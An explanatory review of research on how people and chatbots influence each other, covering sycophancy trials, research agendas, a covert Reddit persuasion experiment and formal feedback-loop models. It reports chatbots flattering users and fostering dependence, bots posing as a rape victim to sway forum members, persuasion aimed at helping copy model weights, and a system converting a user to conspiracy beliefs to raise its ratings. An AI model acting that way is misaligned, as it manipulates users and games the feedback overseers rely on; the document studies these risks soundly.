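# How people and conversational AI influence each other, and how social scientists study it

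## Basic ideas about influence between people and chatbots

A chatbot is a system that converses in ordinary language using a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict and produce language. Talking to chatbots may change what people believe, feel and do. People also change chatbots through the messages they write and the ratings they give to replies. Social scientists and computer scientists study both directions of influence with experiments, surveys, stored conversations and mathematical models. In September 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that 1.2 billion people use the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, every week (Rocha, 2026, *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*).

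Suppose a woman has fallen out with her brother over who should look after their father. She describes the quarrel to a chatbot from her own side, and it replies that her anger makes sense and that she has done more than her share. She feels better and more certain. Two days later she returns with a text message from her brother and asks the chatbot what he meant. By the third week she goes to the chatbot before the friend she used to ring, and she no longer mentions the apology she had half considered at first.

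The woman is invented, but experiments have reproduced parts of her story. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a version that affirmed what they had done, others to a version that did not. The affirmed group rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. In a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found that people who discussed personal matters with an agreeable chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. In a separate experiment with 1,099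 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation with an agreeable chatbot did not lead users to blame the other party more, so the woman may grow surer of her own conduct without thinking any worse of her brother.

She also influences the chatbot. Its replies depend on her account of the quarrel, and her brother's account might well have led to different replies. If she presses the approval button under a reply, the developer may use that rating to train a later version. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the affirming replies about 9% higher in quality, so training on ratings like hers would tend to produce more affirming replies.

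### How developers make a chatbot, and where people come in

Training starts with text. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, puts the amount at hundreds of billions of words or more. The model receives a passage and predicts the next word or piece of a word. The training procedure compares the prediction with the real continuation and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. After very many adjustments, the model can plausibly continue a recipe, a news report or a family argument from a web forum, but it is still a poor conversation partner.

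Learning from human feedback makes a chatbot better. In the classic version, the chatbot produces several replies to the same message and people mark the one they prefer. A second model learns from many of these judgements to predict what people will like, and the developer adjusts the chatbot's weights so that its replies get higher predicted scores. Developers combine this with other methods, such as training the chatbot to follow written rules, and they differ in which reactions they collect. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that people typically give their approval in brief, isolated exchanges, while the public uses the resulting model for weeks or months.

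People influence a chatbot's output in four ways. They wrote the training text, they supply the ratings, and they write the prompt, which is the user's message plus any earlier conversation the software passes to the model. Fourth, many chatbots keep a memory, a store of notes or past chats from which the software copies items into later prompts.

Training text and ratings change a model's weights, while prompts and memory change only the input it receives. If a woman talks to a chatbot for an hour about a quarrel with her brother, the conversation does not change the model's weights, even if the chatbot saves a note about the quarrel. A developer may, however, keep the conversation and train a later model on it.

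### What counts as influence

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, runs some of the largest experiments in this area. One of its researchers, Gausen (2025), defines influence in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* as an AI system convincing a person to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. By this definition, if the woman would have dropped the apology anyway, the chatbot did not influence that decision, even if it warmly approved.

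Influence is a change in what a person believes, feels or does that would not have happened without the interaction. Defining it by whether someone "convinces" another person would be too narrow, because the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* also covers "imperceptible influence", meaning subtle changes in thoughts, feelings or behaviour that happen without the person being aware of them or convinced of anything. Influence need not be intended, and it need not be harmful, as when a chatbot talks someone into seeing a doctor.

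The same test works for the model. A person influences a chatbot if its output would have been different without that person's contribution, whether or not the model has beliefs or feelings. The test is also easier to apply to a model than to a person. A researcher can run the same conversation many times with one sentence changed and see how the replies shift, but can't send the woman back to the first evening to talk to a friend instead.

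A feedback loop requires more than influence in both directions: the person's output must change the system, and the changed system must then influence the person. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes such a loop for recommender systems, the programs that suggest videos, products or routes. Users' choices become training data, the retrained system shapes their next choices, and those choices enter the next round of training.

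### Three time scales

With chatbots the loop can close within minutes, over weeks, or only when a new model replaces the old one.

| Time scale | What changes in people | What changes in the system | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns within a conversation | Mood, confidence, the next message | The text the model receives, which grows with every turn | No |
| Weeks of use by one person | Habits, attachment, choice of confidant | Stored memory, if the chatbot keeps one | No, unless the company replaces the model meanwhile |
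| Successive model generations | Habits and expectations across many users | The model itself, after training on new text and ratings | Yes |

Within a conversation, people and chatbots appear to influence each other over different timescales. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) applies a statistical model to dialogues between people and chatbots and estimates, message by message, how far each side moves the other. People tended to trigger sharper immediate shifts, but the chatbot's influence lasted longer. Its estimated influence on the person remained distinguishable from zero across nine of the person's messages, compared with four messages for the person's influence on the chatbot. A different model of the same conversations might give different durations.

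When people use a chatbot for several weeks, most of the known change is in the person. Ibrahim and colleagues reset the chat history after every conversation, so the chatbot carried nothing over between sessions. Participants still felt more understood by it as the three weeks went on, and the increase was steeper with the agreeable version. Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of memory in a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults, randomly assigning whether the chatbot could use a participant's earlier chats. Access to those chats made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot. The sessions lasted five to ten minutes each weekday, and memory may matter more to someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use the term "longitudinal effects" for impacts that grow, or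 only become visible, as use continues.

Evidence on the slowest loop is more indirect. Cheng and colleagues argue that because users prefer affirming replies, training on users' preferences will make later models more affirming. Their experiments measured this preference but did not test whether training a model on it has that effect. Pedreschi and colleagues note that researchers also do not know how often platforms retrain recommender systems on users' choices.

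### Sycophancy, persuasion, personalisation and relationship-seeking

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to affirm the user's views or actions whether or not this is warranted. Researchers have measured it in different ways, from agreement with false statements to support for a user's politics. Cheng and colleagues add a form that a check for simple agreement would miss, in which the chatbot contradicts the user's stated belief but tells them what they hoped to hear. For example, a user writes that they think they did something wrong, and the chatbot answers that their actions make sense.

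The phrase "whether or not this is warranted" is hard to apply to personal matters, which have no agreed right answer. To get around this, Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 posts from a web forum whose members had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the 11 models they tested said the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of these cases. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a chatbot they built to actively affirm the user with a neutral one that offers several perspectives, without judging whether the affirmation was warranted. The two groups are therefore studying overlapping but different things under the same name, so their numbers do not measure the same quantity.

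Persuasion is an attempt to change a person's beliefs or actions through arguments or appeals in conversation. It usually promotes a position the person does not yet hold, whereas sycophancy tends to reinforce one they already hold. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, though scholars dispute its exact definition.

Personalisation means adapting a chatbot's replies to stored or supplied information about the user. It can range from using someone's name to drawing on months of earlier chats.

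A chatbot is relationship-seeking when its behaviour invites the user to treat it as a social partner. Kirk and colleagues divide this behaviour into human-like cues, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, and actions that build a bond, such as gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. Relationship-seeking is separate from sycophancy, since a chatbot can be affectionate and still disagree, or flatter the user in a formal tone. Ibrahim and colleagues relied on this distinction when they gave all their chatbots the same instructions on tone and varied only how each one responded to the user's views.

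In ordinary use, the four occur together. A chatbot might tell the woman that her brother was unreasonable (sycophancy), remind her that he did the same at Christmas (personalisation), add that it has been worried about her (relationship-seeking) and then argue that she should skip the family dinner (persuasion). Gausen similarly argues that a system can build rapport and then use it to persuade more effectively.

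### How chatbots differ from broadcasts and recommender systems

A television advertisement is the same for every viewer and can't respond to what they say. A recommender system responds to people's clicks and purchases, but it mostly selects among things that other people have made. A chatbot writes each reply during the conversation, so it can respond to the reasons a person has just given. For example, if a user objects that her brother did at least pay for a nurse, the next reply can address that point.

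Mitchell and colleagues argue that chatbots are riskier than earlier technologies because they can personalise, they can remember, and they lead people to see them as human. Recommender systems already do the first two to some degree, but combining them with open conversation is new. This combination also lets a company learn more about a user, because a person explaining a family quarrel reveals far more than a person choosing a film.

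People also reply, adapt and remember in conversation. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, argues that chatbots differ from people by offering less resistance. They are liable to give up a position too readily when challenged, and may fail to push back when a user crosses a social boundary. A friend who has heard about the brother for three weeks might eventually say that she is tired of it.

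### How to read a trial and an effect size

Comparing heavy chatbot users with other people would reveal little about influence. Someone in a bitter family quarrel may turn to a chatbot because of the quarrel, so heavy users could look unhappier even if the chatbot had no effect. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to conditions by chance. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average in temperament, family troubles and everything else, so researchers can attribute a later difference in average outcomes to the condition.

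Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions, on a scale from 1 to 7. The group with the sycophantic chatbot averaged 5.51 and the group with the neutral chatbot 5.70, a gap of 0.19 points. Whether that is a lot depends on how widely people's answers vary in any case. The standard deviation measures this spread, and here the published figures imply one of about 0.95. Dividing the gap by the spread gives the effect size, which researchers write as *d*:

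*d* = (5.70 − 5.51) / 0.95 = 0.20

Because *d* is measured in standard deviations, researchers can use it to compare studies that used different scales. They usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.20 means that a randomly chosen person from the neutral group is more satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

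Statistical significance does not measure the size of an effect. The *p*-value for this gap, after a correction for multiple comparisons, was 0.022, which means that if the two chatbots had the same effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in roughly 2 trials out of 100. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap, but the effect is still small. An average drop of 0.19 points could come from small drops in nearly everyone or large drops in a few people.

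The result holds for the comparison of one chatbot with another, but it cannot by itself show whether the woman would have been better off with no chatbot. For that, a trial needs a group without one, which Ibrahim and colleagues also included. Researchers can randomly assign people to a conversation or to three weeks of use, but experiments on successive generations of a model are harder to run. A developer could train two versions of a model on different feedback and compare their effects on users, but outside researchers cannot do this with a commercial chatbot, and the public has only used the versions that companies chose to release.

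## How the research programme formed and who can carry it out

Much of this research programme is older than the chatbots it now covers. Two proposals appeared nine weeks apart in early 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. One was about the people who judge AI systems during training, the other about how AI systems behave among people. Later proposals covered how months of conversation affect a person.

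### Two proposals from 2019

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019), then at OpenAI, started from the idea of training AI systems on feedback from human judges. Such training copies the judges' mistakes along with their good judgement. People lack knowledge of many subjects and have biases they may not notice, so Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to run experiments on the judges.

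Irving and Askell's main example was debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. The method works only if the argument that convinces people most is also the true one. They suspected that this depends on whether the judge's ability is above some threshold. A judge who drops a bias once somebody points it out would reward honest debaters, but one who likes to hear the bias confirmed would train the debaters to exploit it. They did not know which side of the threshold most people are on.

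AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed using people in their place. In one prototype, two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about it. The judge saw only the rectangles the players drew and, at the end, a single pixel that each player revealed. The honest player usually won. In an informal debate about theoretical computer science, however, a layperson sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest expert failed to notice the misunderstanding. Letting the judge ask questions fixed the problem in the next debate. These trials involved only a handful of people, and they are better evidence about the format of a debate than about how well people judge in general.

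OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), said that the company planned to hire social scientists full time. Several of its researchers had already helped to organise a workshop on the subject at Stanford. The AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* agenda, which credits Irving and Askell, lists questions that are still open, such as whether training improves if developers give more weight to confident raters, or let raters talk to each other before they score. It also describes later experiments with human debaters at OpenAI, in which dishonest players could win by using ambiguous language or arguments with well-hidden flaws.

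The other proposal came from a much larger group. In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues wanted scientists to study AI systems as biologists study animals, by observing what the systems do where they operate. According to Quanta Magazine's *Iyad Rahwan Is the Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Rahwan had wondered why a friend who was an expert on animal behaviour was not studying online bots. He gathered 22 co-authors from fields as far apart as robotics and anthropology. Some came from Google, Facebook and Microsoft, as MIT Media Lab's *Studying the behavior of AI* notes.

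Rahwan and colleagues borrowed four questions from the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen. For a chatbot that flatters its users, a researcher would ask what in a conversation triggers the flattery, what training produced it, who benefits enough from it for it to persist, and which earlier models or design choices it comes from. Market competition can affect whether a behaviour persists and spreads, because, as Rahwan and colleagues observed, websites that do not try to maximise engagement may lose out to more profitable ones that do.

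They complained that AI systems were studied mostly by the engineers who had built them, who rarely had training in experiments on human behaviour. Most of their examples were trading programs, news rankings and driverless cars, but they also saw an urgent need to study "feedback loops in natural settings".

### From single replies to effects over time

Pedreschi and colleagues studied the feedback loop between users and recommender systems. They asked for data that record, in every round, what the system suggested, how users reacted and how the company retrained the system on those reactions. With these data, a researcher could trace how users and the system affected each other. The data sets they reviewed typically held only the users' choices.

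In *Human-machine social systems* (2024), Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues left recommender systems aside and called for a "new sociology of humans and machines" that would study whole groups. A bot can change what happens in an online forum just by acting differently from a person. People also treat a bot differently once they recognise it, and in experiments they cooperate less with it. Even suspecting that bots are present can change how people treat each other.

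*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) focused on one person talking to one chatbot for months, which was not the main subject of either of the other two proposals. Ibrahim later led the three-week trial of agreeable chatbots. Most safety tests at the time sent a model a single prompt and graded the reply. The paper describes a student who talks to a companion chatbot every day for several months. Each reply would pass such a test, but the student may come to depend on the chatbot for decisions and comfort.

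Standard tests also treat all users as alike, and they measure what a model writes but not how it affects the reader. A reply can contain manipulative language and still change nobody's decision. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore wanted experiments that link a particular model behaviour to a measured change in people. Once an experiment has established that link, developers can go back to cheap automated tests to look for the behaviour. This is useful because companies release new versions faster than anyone can run a trial lasting months.

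The British government took up the subject on a larger scale through its AI Security Institute, whose 2025 agenda includes "Human Influence" as one of six risk areas, alongside cyber attacks and criminal misuse. The Human Influence team mainly runs laboratory studies of persuasion, deception, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and influence too subtle for people to notice. In one study, people and chatbots play a game in which a detective chats with another player to work out that player's gender, and the player may have been told to lie. This lets the institute compare how well chatbots and people lie and detect lies, without exposing anyone to real fraud.

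Gausen explains that the institute, a security body, studies friendship with chatbots because influencing a person can be a step towards other dangers, such as getting someone to help copy a model's weights out of its developer's control. The institute's team has now studied nearly 100,000 participants. Its agenda also covers whether people who take a chatbot's advice about health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off.

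In August 2026 Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, asked researchers who build language technology for measures of change in users, records of conversations that span long periods, and training methods that account for long-term effects. They give the example of a user who hints at depression ten times. Within one conversation this may be curiosity, but spread over ten weekly conversations it may signal a serious problem. Both cases involve about the same amount of text, so a safety check that ignores dates cannot distinguish them.

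Mitchell and colleagues also object to giving chatbots personality questionnaires designed for people. They prefer to treat the chatbot as an intervention, like a drug in a medical trial, and give the questionnaires to its users. This departs from the approach of Rahwan and colleagues, who in 2019 presented machines as a class of actors to observe.

The essay *Field Theory* (Nelson, 2026) sets out the broadest of the recent agendas, covering work, policing and welfare as well as conversation. Nelson wants social scientists to ask who gains and who loses from AI systems. Nelson also wants them to combine large data sets with ethnography, the long-term observation of people in their own surroundings, because the data sets alone can hide differences between communities.

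### Is any of this new?

A media psychologist could object that other fields have been doing this for decades. Mitchell and colleagues trace the measurement of dependence to a 1956 paper by Horton and Wohl, who described the one-sided bonds that audiences form with broadcast performers. Tsvetkova and colleagues recount how psychologists who study computers as social actors found, long before ChatGPT, that people are polite to computers and return their favours. Nelson goes back further, to W. E. B. Du Bois, who documented in 1902 how automation displaced Black craftspeople in the United States.

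The objection is largely right about the study of people. Psychologists never took the single output as their unit of study, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that psychology and research on human-computer interaction have led the work on long-term chatbot use. But computer scientists have changed how they test AI systems, with some now measuring people rather than grading replies.

Chatbots, however, create a problem that studies of broadcasting did not have. A trial randomly assigns each person a chatbot, but the person's own messages help determine what the chatbot writes. If talkative participants change their minds more, their conversations may have contained better arguments, or talkative people may simply be easier to persuade. Random assignment shows the effect of the chatbot as a whole, but not which sentences produced it. The product can also change between studies, which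 makes an old result hard to repeat.

### Who does the work

Companies, government institutes and universities all do this research, often together. One large study of political persuasion had nearly 77,000 participants and authors from the AI Security Institute, the London School of Economics (LSE), Stanford, MIT and Oxford, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*. A single researcher can also belong to several of these institutions. Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* describes the study's lead author, Kobi Hackenburg, as a doctoral student at Oxford, the head of persuasion research at the AI Security Institute and a visiting fellow at the LSE.

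The institute can pay for samples that few university departments could afford, and it tests advanced models in cooperation with the companies that make them. Universities contribute methods and are freer to choose questions that no ministry or company has asked, while company teams have access to users.

Experiments with people are still a small part of computer science. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a count in which studies involving human data made up about 9% of the papers at two leading AI conferences from 2021 to 2023.

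### How access to data shapes the questions

A company can read what its users write, subject to its privacy rules, and it can change the product for some of them and compare the results. Pedreschi and colleagues describe such an experiment at Twitter. The company showed some users posts newest first and others a personalised ranking, which an outside team could not have done. The ranking amplified political messages, and mainstream parties of the right gained more from it than those of the left.

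Outsiders also face legal risks. Studying a commercial system may require fake accounts, which can break the operator's terms of service. When Rahwan and colleagues were writing, it was unclear whether breaking those terms could lead to civil or criminal penalties in the United States, and they thought this uncertainty would discourage researchers.

Most outside researchers therefore work with one of three substitutes, each of which gives up something that a company has.

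| Source of evidence | Can the researchers change the chatbot? | Do people use it for their own purposes? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own users | Yes | Yes | Outsiders can rarely check the data |
| Paid participants | Yes, within the limits of the model they use | Usually not, since the researchers set the task or timetable | People drop out, and they know that researchers are watching |
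| Donated chats | No | Yes | Donors select themselves, and there is no comparison group |
| A platform the researchers build | Yes | Sometimes | Its users and design may differ from those of commercial chatbots |

These limits affect what researchers ask. University teams can run trials that last a few weeks, so there is good evidence on the effects of a few weeks of flattery. Companies can count the topics that millions of people discuss, as Anthropic has done with conversations on its chatbot Claude, so those topics are well described. Ibrahim and colleagues point to a study that combined both kinds of evidence by pairing millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of the same users. Outsiders can hardly study the slowest loop because they lack the companies' training records.

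Data donation partly closes the gap. Users export their conversations and give researchers an anonymised copy, so the research no longer depends on the company's goodwill. The chats are real and may span many months. But people will probably not donate conversations they are ashamed of, and those may matter most for research on dependence or delusion.

Paid online participants, the mainstay of university research, have also become a less reliable source of data. AI systems can now fill in questionnaires, and a study of how chatbots affect people is worth little if some of the responses come from AI. Nelson reports a warning that AI-generated participants could be an "existential threat" to social science.

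Nelson also sees a strong case for social scientists to refuse to use proprietary models. Companies do not disclose the training data, they update models without warning, and they can withdraw access or raise the price. A model with public weights stays the same for as long as a researcher keeps a copy, and anyone can repeat the experiment. But much of the public talks to proprietary chatbots, and if social scientists did not study them, only the companies could study their effects. Researchers need the actual product to study what it does to its users. Open models may be enough to study what a conversation can do in principle, since the persuasion study mentioned above found that small, widely available models can be trained to persuade as well as very large ones.

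### Conflicts of interest

A company that studies its own chatbot has an interest in what the research finds. If daily use made people lonelier, publishing that finding could lose the company customers and help people who are suing it. Even with accurate data, the company can bias its research by avoiding an awkward question, comparing its chatbot with a weak alternative, or withholding a result. Readers can look for the first two in a published study, but they can't see results that were never published.

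The Twitter experiment shows that company data can produce an uncomfortable result, but not how often such results go unpublished. Company employees also help write the research agendas. The 2024 paper on interaction harms had an author who worked at OpenAI, and Google researchers led the 2026 call for long-term measurement. Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless named private control of data as a major obstacle and asked for policies that would let public research and companies inform each other.

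Researchers outside the companies also vary in how independent they are. A university team that relies on a company for access may hesitate to offend it, and Rahwan and colleagues warned that companies could take legal action over research that damages their reputation. The AI Security Institute describes itself as an independent partner to the laboratories, but it works with them on testing and belongs to a government that puts AI at the centre of its plans for economic growth. It also says it cannot publish all its methods and aims, because some of the work is sensitive.

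Company studies are still useful because they are often the only evidence on ordinary use. They are more trustworthy if the team published its analysis plan before seeing the data and if outside researchers could repeat the analysis. The strongest check is an independent trial that finds the same effect with different participants and funding.

### Consent and the Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided the problem of paid participants by experimenting on people who did not know they were in a study. From November 2024 to March 2025, the team used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated replies on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The team wanted to see whether the replies could change people's minds. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, a human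 researcher checked each reply for harmful content before it was posted. The Decoder reports a total of 1,783 comments.

Some of the accounts claimed identities that made their arguments harder to dismiss. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and a third as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement, according to Notebookcheck. The team also inferred personal details about the people the bots were answering from their earlier posts, including age, gender, ethnicity and political leaning, and gave these to the bots. The forum's moderators said that the university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, and that the team had switched to personalised ones without approval.

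The moderators made the experiment public on 26 April 2025. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that they called it "psychological manipulation" and pointed out that the forum bans undisclosed AI. They also complained to the university. A university spokeswoman told Ho (2025) of The Washington Post that an ethics committee had reviewed the project the year before, and that the Reddit experiment was one of the project's four studies. Within days, Reddit's chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action, and the university told 404 Media that it was investigating and that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

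The researchers argued that the lack of field experiments on AI persuasion left an unacceptable gap in knowledge, and that the benefits outweighed the risks. They had a point about the gap, because people who know they are in a study may argue differently, and someone trying to sway a forum in secret would not ask its members for consent first. Research ethics sometimes permits deception, usually when the risk is small and the researchers explain the deception to participants afterwards.

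This experiment does little to justify that exception. The forum's members came to argue with other people, under rules that promised no hidden bots, and some of them may have confided in a bot posing as a rape survivor. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias called the experiment unethical without reservation in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, even though they wrote for a coalition of independent technology researchers, which has every reason to want more outside research. The team decided not to publish, so the gap in knowledge remained even though the members had borne the risk. The damage may also outlast the experiment. If Tsvetkova and colleagues are right about suspicion, members who now wonder whether an opponent is a bot may treat real people worse.

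The moderators pointed to an alternative, described in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). OpenAI had tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of the same forum. With this method, no member talks to a bot without knowing it, but the person who wrote the original post never answers the AI's argument, so the method cannot show whether that person would have changed their mind. It also depends on access to the forum's content, and OpenAI has an agreement with Reddit to use its content for training. A field experiment with consent would be a middle option between undisclosed bots and offline tests. A forum could ask for volunteers who agree to meet some AI accounts over the following months without knowing which ones, and the researchers could identify the accounts at the end.

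People who join a long study also cannot know, when they consent, what they will later tell a chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, in which researchers return to participants during the study and let them change what they have agreed to. They also suggest technical protections such as local differential privacy, which adds random noise to each person's data before it leaves their device, so that researchers can estimate totals but learn little about any individual. These measures protect the participants, but their conversations can also contain other people's information. If the woman who quarrelled with her brother donated her conversations, the researchers would receive his text message without his consent.

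## Formal models of the feedback loop and simulated users

Researchers use mathematical models to work out where a feedback loop would lead if certain assumptions held, but the models don't establish whether those assumptions hold for people and chatbots. A model needs no participants, consent forms or company data, and researchers can run it for as many rounds as they like.

### A toy model

Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her brother puts her own share of the blame 10 percentage points too low. The chatbot, working from her account, puts it 12 points too low. She moves 30% of the way from her estimate to the chatbot's, so her error is now 10.6 points. Evidence from outside the conversation, such as a talk with her father, may remove part of the error. If the same thing happens every round, her bias *b* follows this equation:

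*b*(next) = *b*[1 + *a*(*k* − 1) − *c*]

Here *k* is how much the system amplifies the bias, *a* is how far the person moves toward the system, and *c* is the share of the bias that outside evidence corrects. The equation is an illustration and the numbers are invented.

With *a* = 0.3, *k* = 1.2 and *c* = 0, the bias grows by 6% a round and after ten rounds is 1.79 times its starting size, or about 18 points. With *c* = 0.1, it shrinks by 4% a round, to 0.66 times its starting size after ten rounds. The threshold between growth and shrinkage is *c* = *a*(*k* − 1), which is a correction of 0.06 here. Near the threshold, small measurement errors can change whether the model predicts growth or shrinkage. After ten rounds, the bias is 10% larger if *c* is 0.05 and 10% smaller if *c* is 0.07.

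Researchers could estimate *k* by giving a system judgements with a known bias and comparing that bias with the bias in its output. Laboratory experiments have measured amplification of this kind. Researchers could estimate *a* by showing people the system's answer and recording how much of the gap between their own judgement and that answer people close. Estimating *c* requires a comparison group that does not use the system, because people correct some of their errors anyway. All three values would probably differ between a single message, a week of use and a new model generation. They would also change as the bias grew, because a person's share of the blame cannot fall below zero.

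Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a fuller model in which the system holds people back instead of amplifying their errors. Each person has an assistant that keeps a running estimate of the person's values. The assistant pulls the person toward that estimate with strength α, and updates the estimate at rate λ. Experience pulls the person, at rate *w*, toward the values that would serve best in current conditions. If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, and people do not influence one another, these equations imply that a person's values trail behind conditions by

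lag = *v*(1 + α/λ) / *w*

With α = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, the lag is four times what it would be without an assistant. An assistant that updates faster shortens the lag, which fits Tomašev and colleagues' conclusion that a fixed pull toward past values risks locking those values in. They also describe "trust traps", in which people keep using an assistant because it matches their values, even though those values no longer suit their circumstances. The most doubtful assumption is that every situation has a best set of values, which may be reasonable for saving habits but is hard to apply to forgiving a brother.

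### Performative prediction

The toy model leaves out how a system learns from the people it has influenced. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied this with examples such as a bank that predicts whether borrowers will default. If the bank expects a default and charges a higher interest rate, it makes the default more likely. A prediction is performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. Developers usually respond to changed data by retraining the model, and Perdomo and colleagues asked under what conditions repeated retraining converges to a stable model.

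Let θ be a model's weights and D(θ) the data people produce while that model is in use. A model θ\* is performatively stable if, among all possible models, it makes the smallest average error on D(θ\*). Retraining the model on the data it helped produce then gives the same model.

One published example of the feedback loop is a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. A chatbot version, with invented numbers, might start with a group of users of whom 70% want to hear that they are right. The developer estimates this share and adjusts the chatbot to match, which changes the true share to 70% plus a fifth of the difference between the estimate and 50%. An estimate of 70% therefore raises the share to 74%. Retraining on the new data raises it to 74.8%, and with further retraining it settles at 75%. The model is then exactly right about its users, but more of them want to be told they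 are right than before. The model is stable in the sense that retraining no longer changes it, but it can still have a bad effect on people.

In this example, an estimate of 83% would have a slightly smaller error than the stable estimate, because it pushes users further toward wanting agreement and so makes them easier to predict. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which the stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. A developer who tried to minimize error after deployment could therefore have a reason to change what users want.

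The main theorem gives a condition for retraining to converge on a single stable model:

εβ/γ < 1

ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. The loss measures the model's error; β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the minimum for how sharply the loss curves. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the chatbot example, the distance falls from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2.

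Without the condition, a stable model may not exist. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. With repeated retraining, the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A traffic forecast could alternate in the same way if every driver avoided the road it predicted would be busy.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, removed the restriction on how people respond. In their setup, the developer picks at random among the successive models that a learning algorithm has produced. This mixture is stable if, over time, the algorithm does about as well as the best single model chosen in hindsight. In the alternating example, a developer who retrains on all past data, not just the latest, ends up predicting about one half, and no fixed prediction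 would have done better. Their specific guarantees are for convex losses, which are shaped like a bowl. The loss of a large language model does not have this shape, so the guarantees do not carry over directly to chatbots.

The 2020 framework assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whenever a developer deploys it. This is its most doubtful assumption, since someone who has used a chatbot for a year may react differently from a newcomer. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, therefore let the response depend on the population's current state as well as on the deployed model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such extensions still treat the environment as wholly determined by past deployments. A recession or a rival chatbot would also change what users write.

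### When the system can change the preferences it is judged by

Perdomo and colleagues judged a model by its prediction errors. A chatbot that serves its user's preferences is harder to judge, because it may change those preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds the person's state of mind to the standard mathematical description of a decision-making system. The system's actions can change that state, and the state determines how the person rates those actions.

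In their central example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who does not want them and rates the first one −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. The total over three steps is +100, so a system that maximises the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him. If Bob was a conspiracy theorist when the developer recorded his preferences, a system that follows those preferences will keep him one, and will convert him back if he changes his mind.

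Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts when a person changes.

| Rule | Which preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | Any influence is acceptable if the person approves afterwards |
| Initial | Those the person started with | The system may lock them in, or make the later person miserable |
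| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | The system cannot help people improve on that path, and may still push them off it |
| Constrained real-time | Current ones, as long as the system does not alter how they develop | Often the system can do nothing |
| Myopic | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Influence that works at once, such as clickbait, still pays |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
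| Unambiguously desirable | Every set the person could come to have, each at least as satisfied as with no system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Each rule either permitted influence that seems objectionable or was so cautious that the system could hardly act. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary learning from human feedback resembles the "final" rule. Raters judge a reply after reading it, so training can reward replies that win them over by flattery or hiding information.

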